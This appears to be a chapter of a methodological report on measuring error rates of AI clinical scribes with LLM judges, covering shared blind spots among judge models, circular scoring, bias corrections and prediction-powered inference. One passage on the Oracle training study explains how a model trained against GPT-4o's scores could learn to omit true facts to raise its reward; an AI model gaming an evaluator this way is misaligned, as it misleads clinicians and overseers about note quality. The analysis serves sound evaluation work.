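The judge reads 90% of the facts correctly in every row. When its errors overlap completely with the scribe's, it finds no errors in the notes. When half overlap, the measured error rate is correct even though half the flags are wrong, so a correct total doesn't prove that the judge is sound. Real scribes also make errors that the judge doesn't share. If the scribe in this example made 50 more of these, the judge in the complete-overlap row would report an error rate of 5% when the true rate was 15%.

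Direct measurements suggest that AI judges share blind spots even across model families. In their review of healthcare judges, Li and colleagues treat this as a problem within families, in which a GPT judge passes errors that GPT models generally fail to recognise. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, however, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of answers to general prompts, each with a known better answer. The judges were right about 92% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. At that error rate, when one judge was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

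The team converts this overlap into an effective number of judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3 ÷ 2.12), so agreement among all three is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent judges. Using models from different companies hardly helped, because the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Gemini models (0.40).

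Wrong labels in the test set may explain part of the overlap. Each judge made only about 32 errors, so a dozen mislabelled pairs would add considerably to the errors they seemed to share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLMs and a different kind of automated judge, but couldn't separate shared training from other causes, such as disagreement among the human raters.

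Both studies measured overlap between judges, not between a scribe and its judge, so neither shows how many of a scribe's errors a judge would miss. They do show that an evaluator can't assume a scribe and a judge are independent just because they come from different companies.

### A Swiss study that used one contestant as the reference

*AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System* (Gładysz, Fiumedinisi and colleagues, 2026) used circular scoring rules. Two physicians at a hospital in Aarau saw 12 simulated patients with hand disorders and documented each visit in four ways. Claude 3, o1-preview and GPT-4 then rated the 48 notes on a ten-item version of the PDQI-9.

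| How the physician made the note | Mean score (of 50) |
|---|---|
| Dictated it to a secretary | 46.7 |
| Dictated it into speech-recognition software and corrected the text | 46.3 |
| Dictated it, then edited a draft by a GPT-4o system | 46.3 |
| Recorded the whole visit, then edited a draft by the same system | 47.3 |

The speech-recognition notes were the reference for two items, freedom from hallucination and freedom from bias. They received 5 out of 5 on both by rule, and the models scored the other notes against them. If the software transcribed a word incorrectly and the physician didn't notice, a note with the correct word could lose marks for hallucination.

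The rule had little effect on the totals. The other notes averaged at least 4.7 on each of these items, so the reference notes led by at most about 0.6 points and still tied for last overall.

The other eight items are a bigger problem because the models rated them without a transcript or any other source. Their accuracy scores of 4.7 to 5.0 show only that the notes looked plausible. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges' balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on faulty and sound items) was at most 0.587 without the source document and at least 0.775 with it, where guessing gives 0.5.

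Krippendorff's alpha for the three models' total scores was −0.433. With three raters it can't fall much below −0.5, so nearly all the variation came from differences between the raters rather than between the notes.

OpenAI's GPT-4 also wrote the patients' cases, its GPT-4o drafted half the notes, and its o1-preview and GPT-4 were two of the three raters. These two raters didn't consistently favour GPT-4o's drafts. o1-preview gave both sets of them a perfect 50, while GPT-4 gave them 44, two points less than it gave the other notes.

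Gładysz and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and call for clinicians to review such notes in future. Yet they conclude that AI saved time "without compromising documentation quality". These scores can't establish the claim about quality. The circularity doesn't affect the time measurements, because an observer took them with a stopwatch.

### Why a training score can't prove an improvement

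In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a team at Oracle Health AI trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write notes that score well with GPT-4o. GPT-4o listed the claims in each dialogue. The small model then wrote three notes on it, and GPT-4o split each note into claims and calculated the note's precision and recall. The reward was ten times the F1 score. Training made notes with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

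F1 rose from 0.732 to 0.782 on dialogues held back from training, and from 0.753 to 0.788 on ACI-Bench. Since the test dialogues were new, the model can't have memorised the answers. But GPT-4o also scored the tests, so the model could have raised its F1 by learning what GPT-4o tends to list, overlook and accept.

The paper describes the precision check in two ways, as a comparison with the dialogue and as a comparison with GPT-4o's list of facts. Suppose the list is the standard, and GPT-4o includes 19 of the 20 facts about the woman with the cough but omits her rash from penicillin. A note with all 20 facts then has a precision of 19/20 and earns a reward of 9.7, while a note that omits only the rash earns 10. Training would push the model to leave out a true and useful fact, and doing so would raise its test score.

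Jhaveri and colleagues also gave GPT-5 the dialogue and asked it to compare notes the model wrote before and after training. No clinician compared the notes. The researchers call the GPT-5 evaluation independent, but GPT-5 comes from the same company as GPT-4o. The prompt also labelled the notes "Base" and "GRPO", the name of the training method, so GPT-5 could identify which note was supposed to be better. It preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity, and counted fewer omissions and hallucinations in them. The researchers report in the abstract that GPT-5 also preferred these notes for factuality, but in the results section they describe the two as almost equal.

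The notes probably did improve somewhat. GPT-4o scored the training notes but didn't write them, and in the *Preference Leakage* experiments, learning from a model's preferences caused much less leakage (5.2%) than learning from its text (23.6%). But we won't know how much the notes improved until clinicians, or at least an unrelated judge, compare unlabelled notes in random order.

The same problem can occur without training. In the Optum study, the verifier that sent failed notes back for revision also decided whether the revised notes passed. The higher pass rate after revision therefore partly measures how well the notes satisfied that verifier.

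### When experts only confirm a model's verdict

Clinician review is still circular if the clinicians start from a model's output. Fox and colleagues call a result an endorsement rather than a measurement when the reviewer could see the verdict under review. Their physician called far more facts critical after reading the model's reasons than when working blind. In other studies, a model supplies the label itself, which led DeLucia and colleagues to report inflated agreement for some of their judges.

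Hiding the models' verdicts from clinicians doesn't help if a model has chosen what they review. In Fox and colleagues' study of three commercial scribes, Claude Opus 5 proposed all 13,678 possible errors and set aside more than half as unimportant before a panel of models assessed any. Between them, a physician author and an independent clinician reviewed 46 of the possible errors without knowing which ones the panel had confirmed. They accepted 45 as genuine, including all 13 that the panel had rejected, but their review couldn't reveal errors that Claude hadn't proposed. The published error rate therefore omits any kind of error that Claude can't recognise, which makes the scribes look better than they are.

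### An audit in four steps

The evaluator starts an audit by diagramming the dependencies: listing every component in the table of seven places, noting which model and version produced it, and drawing an arrow from each model to whatever it influenced. The result may be circular if arrows lead from the same model family to both the note and the score. In the Oracle study, GPT-4o influenced the note through the rewards and the result through the test score. A diagram can show such links but not whether they changed the score. It can also miss hidden links, so if a vendor won't name its model or training data, the evaluator should assume that a link is possible.

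The next step is to replace one component at a time with a model from another family and rerun the evaluation. Fox and colleagues did this with the reviewer in their scribe study. Under the same strict instruction, Claude Opus 5 confirmed an error in 27.8% of the sampled notes and GPT-5.5 in 54.8%. Adding GPT-5.5 as a second opinion, with a third model to settle disagreements, changed Claude's rate by only one percentage point. The team didn't replace the model that proposed the errors, so the effect of changing it is unknown.

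Each replacement should be tested on notes from at least two scribes. If a new judge raises both scribes' error rates equally, it is probably just stricter. If it raises only the rate of the scribe related to the old judge, the old judge was probably passing that scribe's errors. A changed result shows that the score depends on the replaced component, but not which version is right. If the result doesn't change, both families may still be making the same mistake. A weaker open-weight judge can be useful because, in Hossain and colleagues' tests, its errors correlated at only 0.07 with the leading models' errors. It will make more mistakes, so its disagreements are better used to choose notes for a clinician to check than counted as votes.

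Planting known errors in checked notes measures what the judge misses without relying on another model's opinion. People should choose the errors, because a model may plant only the kinds that models can detect. Fox and colleagues' judge ranked the faulty text below the sound text in 94% of pairs with errors they constructed themselves, but in only 83% of pairs with MEDEC's human-made errors, although MEDEC's lack of transcripts may explain some of the difference. The best errors to plant are ones that clinicians have already found in the scribe's real notes. Even a judge that catches every planted error may miss kinds that nobody thought to plant.

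Only the last step can expose a mistake that all the models share. Clinicians listen to a random sample of recordings and write down the facts, then mark the errors in the scribe's notes before they see any fact sheet, flag or score from a model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) similarly accepts clinicians' labels as a reference standard only if they are adjudicated and fixed in advance, independently of the judge. Otherwise, evaluators should report the result as the rate of agreement between the judge and clinicians, not as a detection rate.

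A blind sample can't show where in the process a dependence arose, and clinicians miss errors too. Even if they find no serious errors in a sample of 60 notes that the judge passed, up to about 5% of all the notes it passes could still contain one. The evaluator must also keep the sample out of prompt-writing and training, because a judge tuned on these labels would need a new test set.

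## Turning flags and ratings into an error rate

The share of notes a judge flags rarely equals the share that is faulty. After clinicians label a sample of notes without seeing the judge's verdicts, an evaluator can use their labels to correct the judge's count on the other notes.

### Correcting the flagged share

Flags come from faulty notes that the judge catches and from sound notes that it flags by mistake:

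flagged share = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

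Suppose a judge flags 60 of 300 notes (20%) for omissions. If it detects 36.9% of faulty notes and wrongly flags 6.2% of sound ones, as the single-prompt judge did on the omission benchmark, the estimated share of faulty notes is (20 − 6.2) ÷ (36.9 − 6.2), or 45%. As a check, 45% of 300 is 135 faulty notes. The judge would flag about 50 of those and about 10 of the 165 sound notes, for a total of 60.

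If the detection rate were 50%, the same 60 flags would give an estimated error rate of about 32%, or 95 faulty notes instead of 135.

The formula also magnifies small errors in the flagged share. Here the detection rate is 30.7 points above the false-alarm rate, so a one-point error moves the estimate by 3.3 points. The best simple judge on that benchmark had a detection rate of 8.3% and a false-alarm rate of 6.5%, a gap of only 1.8 points. A one-point error would move its estimate by about 56 points, so that judge's flags can't be turned into a useful error rate.

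### Why the two rates must come from local notes

On real scribes' notes, the same single-prompt judge had a detection rate of 85.1% and a false-alarm rate of 44.2%. With those figures, 60 flags in 300 notes would give an estimated true rate of −59%. Because that is impossible, the evaluator can tell that the detection and false-alarm rates don't fit the notes. But if the wrong rates gave an estimate of 45%, the evaluator would have no reason to doubt it from the result alone.

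The rates also differ between products. In Fox and colleagues' study, the judge's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. Experts therefore need to label notes from the scribe being tested, made with the same template and from similar consultations. The judge's model, prompt and threshold must also stay the same.

Applying the judge's error rates on one scribe's notes to another scribe's notes can make two equally accurate scribes appear to differ. Suppose 20% of each scribe's notes are faulty, and the judge catches half of the faulty notes from each. If it wrongly flags 5% of the first scribe's sound notes and 15% of the second's, it will flag 14% of the first scribe's notes and 22% of the second's. An evaluator who uses the judge's error rates for the first scribe to correct both figures will estimate that 20% of the first scribe's notes and 38% of the second's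 are faulty.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this mistake can reverse a comparison. On a set of biology exam questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. When Fiedler corrected one judge's verdicts with the same error rates for both models, Gemma appeared to be 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points less. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the judge was so poor at assessing Gemma's answers that the interval then ran from 64 points less accurate to 53 points more accurate.

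### How uncertainty in the rates widens the interval

The interval around a corrected rate has to allow for chance in the notes the judge scored and in both samples used to measure its error rates. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, Lee and colleagues' formula is:

standard error = √[F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² × A(1 − A)/s + T² × D(1 − D)/f] ÷ (D − A)

F is the share of n notes that were flagged, and T is the estimated true rate. A is the false-alarm rate, measured on s sound notes, and D is the detection rate, measured on f faulty notes. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of T.

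The benchmark rates came from 293 faulty and 112 sound notes, so the interval around 45% runs from about 26% to 64%. If those rates were known exactly, it would run from 30% to 60%. Running the judge on more notes shrinks only the first term under the root. Even with unlimited notes, the interval would be about 34% to 56%.

Few hospitals can label 405 notes. If experts labelled 100 random notes and found 45 faulty, and the judge had the same two rates on them, the corrected estimate would have a margin of error of about 28 points either way. Ignoring the judge and reporting the experts' own 45% would give a margin of about 10 points, because correcting for a judge this weak adds so much uncertainty.

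Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be to improve on human labels alone. If it is equally accurate on faulty and sound notes, it must be right more than about 85% of the time on both, even if it can score unlimited notes. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers, and none was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

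### Prediction-powered inference

A more general method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't require the evaluator to estimate detection and false-alarm rates separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for combining a small set of measured values with predictions from any machine-learning model. Experts label a random sample of notes, and the evaluator measures how far the judge's total is off on that sample, then applies the same adjustment to the rest:

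estimate = judge's share on the other notes + (experts' share − judge's share on the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 60 of 300 notes, or 20%, as before. On a random sample of 100 more notes from the same batch, it flags 22 and the experts find 46 faulty. The judge's rate is 24 percentage points too low on the sample, so the estimated error rate is 20 + 24, or 44%.

The method also works for ratings. Suppose a judge gives 1,000 notes an average score of 42 out of 50. If its scores on a random sample of those notes average three points higher than the experts', the corrected average is 39.

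The original method gives the judge's verdicts full weight, so a poor judge can make the interval wider than the one from expert labels alone. A tuned version, *PPI++* (2023), chooses a weight from the data according to how informative the judge is:

estimate = experts' share + weight × (judge's share on the other notes − judge's share on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge out. For the weak judge in the example, the best weight is about 0.36, which gives 46 + 0.36 × (20 − 22), or about 45%.

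The table shows the approximate 95% margins for each method when experts label 100 random notes, the judge alone scores another 300, and 45% of all notes are faulty.

| Method | Judge with 36.9% detection, 6.2% false alarms | Judge with 90% detection, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±10 points | ±10 points |
| Correction formula | ±28 points | ±9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±11 points | ±8 points |
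| Tuned version | ±9 points | ±7 points |

The weak judge saves almost no expert time under any method. With tuning, the strong judge reduces the margin of error by about a third. Achieving the same reduction with expert labels alone would take more than twice as many of them.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) found the same order on real votes from Chatbot Arena. They used human labels for 10% of the comparisons between pairs of models and AI verdicts for the rest. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned version, 35 to 44 with the original and 76 to 96 with the correction formula.

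The correction formula has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the evaluator has added extra faulty notes to the labelled sample. Prediction-powered inference then gives a biased answer, because it assumes that the labelled notes are faulty as often as the others. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both sets, which they may not be if the added notes have unusually obvious errors. For a routine estimate of one scribe's error rate, a fresh random sample and the tuned method are the safer choice.

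### Why experts must also check the agreements

To save time, an evaluator may ask experts to review only the notes where the judge and a reference disagree, and assume that both are right about the rest. This leaves out every error that both missed. Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests call this discrepant analysis and have long known that it tends to make a new test look better than it is.

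Suppose we compare the judge's 60 flags with those from a second check, based on a model-made fact sheet. Experts review all 50 notes on which the two checks disagree, half of the notes that both flagged, and a fifth of those that neither flagged.

| Flagged by | Notes | Reviewed by experts | Found faulty | Estimated faulty in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 20 | 18 | 36 |
| Judge only | 20 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
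| Fact sheet only | 30 | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Neither | 210 | 42 | 6 | 30 |

If the evaluator reviewed only the disagreements, they would count 40 + 12 + 18 = 70 faulty notes, or 23%, and conclude that the judge caught 52 of them (74%). Sampling the agreements raises the estimate to 96 faulty notes, or 32%, and lowers the judge's estimated detection rate to 50% (48 of 96). The correction formula wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it gives 23% again when used with the inflated detection rate.

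Each reviewed note in the bottom row represents five notes, so the sample must not be too small. With six faulty notes among the 42 reviewed, the full 210 could contain from about 15 to 60.

The evaluator also has to weight the groups as the table does. The standard form of prediction-powered inference assumes the notes for expert review are chosen without regard to the judge's verdict. Chen and colleagues outline an extension that allows different sampling rates if the evaluator knows the rates and weights each note accordingly.

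The same limit applies to a physician's review of Fox and colleagues' multi-step method. The physician sided with the method on all ten notes where it disagreed with a simpler judge, but those verdicts don't show how often both judges missed an omission.

### Two published rates: 31.3% and 5.3%

Fox and colleagues (2026) found at least one confirmed error in 177 of 565 notes (31.3%) in their census of three commercial scribes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports serious errors in 19 of 356 notes (5.3%) from a pilot at the University of California, Davis.

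| | Census | Hospital pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 142 staged or scripted | Real clinic visits, July to August 2024 |
| Scribes | Three | One |
| Who looked for errors | AI models | Volunteer physicians, each checking drafts of their own visits |
| Evidence | The transcript | The physician's knowledge and memory of the visit |
| What counted | Any error that a panel of models failed to refute | An error rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for potential harm |
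| Notes with such an error | 31.3% | 5.3% |

Most of the gap comes from what each study counted. The pilot's physicians looked for omissions, hallucinations, bias, and information from the visit that the scribe had wrongly included or misattributed. They rated each error from 0, a negligible risk, to 5, a serious and imminent one. They found no errors rated above 0 in 242 notes. The other 114 (32%) had at least one error rated 1 or higher, which is almost exactly the census figure. The studies also found omissions in similar shares of notes, 18% in the pilot and 15.4% in the census.

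These matches are partly luck, because the products, consultations and reviewers all differed. The census rate also depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for those from PriMock57, 28.3% for those from ACI-Bench, and even lower for those the team wrote itself.

The pilot's headline figure is much lower because the pilot graded severity more strictly. Models graded 476 of the census's 617 graded findings (77%) as critical, but an error could count as critical just because it might plausibly change what a doctor does. The pilot's physicians gave 23 of 142 errors (16%) a severity rating of 4 or 5. They gave a 3 to a note that wrongly said the patient was taking methadone, and a 2 to one that listed a spouse's anxiety medicine as the patient's. Both would probably have been critical under the census rubric. The census had also filtered out less important errors before grading, which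 raised the critical share.

The reviewers probably contributed as well. The physicians usually checked a draft a few hours after the visit and took a median of 38 seconds to fill in the form. They knew things about the patient that a transcript wouldn't contain, but could easily have forgotten a detail that the scribe missed. They were early adopters who had volunteered for the pilot, and most reviewed fewer than the 20 notes requested. The census models had the full transcript and searched each note twelve times, though the panel rejected about nine in ten of the errors submitted to it.

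Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study that shows how large this effect can be. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the AI-written notes, and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

Missing patient records explain a smaller part of the gap. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the census rate to 24.8%. That figure assumes a record would have prevented all of those errors and caused no new ones, so it isn't a forecast for a hospital.

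Neither study measured how many errors its reviewers missed, so both published rates are still flagged shares rather than error rates. In the planted-error study of patient messages, physicians caught only about a third of the faulty drafts. If the pilot's physicians also caught a third of the notes with serious errors, and raised no false alarms, their 5.3% flagged share would mean a true rate of about 16%. The tasks are too different to use 16% as an estimate, but the calculation shows why 5.3% shouldn't be read as the scribe's true rate of serious errors.

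### What a report must state

NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but, as Fox and colleagues point out, it sets no standard for measuring one. Another team can check a rate only if the report gives:

1. The scribe, its version or the dates of the notes, the note template, the kind of consultation, and any recordings left out.
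2. The definition of an error, with examples of each severity grade and the rules for inferences and for facts recorded in the wrong section.
3. The kinds of error nobody looked for. The census didn't search for biased language, so its rate for that is unknown, not zero.
4. What the percentage is a share of. Omissions were 23.1% of the census's findings but affected 15.4% of its notes.
5. The judge's model, version, prompt, settings and threshold, and whether the evaluator chose the threshold before seeing the results.
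6. How many experts took part, how they chose the notes, what they could see, and who settled disagreements.
7. The number of notes flagged by both judge and experts, by only one of them, and by neither, separately for each scribe. If experts reviewed some groups more heavily, the report also needs the size of each group and the share reviewed.
8. The flagged share, the corrected rate, the correction method, and an interval that includes uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

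Fiedler recommends a similar list for AI judges in general, and adds that when a judge's detection rate is close to its false-alarm rate, evaluators should weaken their claims rather than pick the correction that gives the most favourable result.

The interval also has to account for notes from the same consultation, since one difficult recording can cause errors in several of them. Fox and colleagues repeatedly resampled whole consultations at random, which gave an interval of 27.0% to 35.6% for the census rate. They ran their panel only once, so the interval doesn't include variation between runs. When they sampled a fifth of the notes, the interval was 20.5% to 36.6%, too wide to distinguish two scribes whose rates differ by ten points.

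The census meets most of these requirements. Fox and colleagues published their prompts, model versions and all 618 findings with evidence from the transcripts, and they spent about $530 on model calls for the search and review. But they withheld the scribes' names and notes, partly because of the vendors' terms, and had no version numbers for the products. Another team can therefore repeat the method on a scribe it has access to, but can't recheck the published rate for any of the three products.
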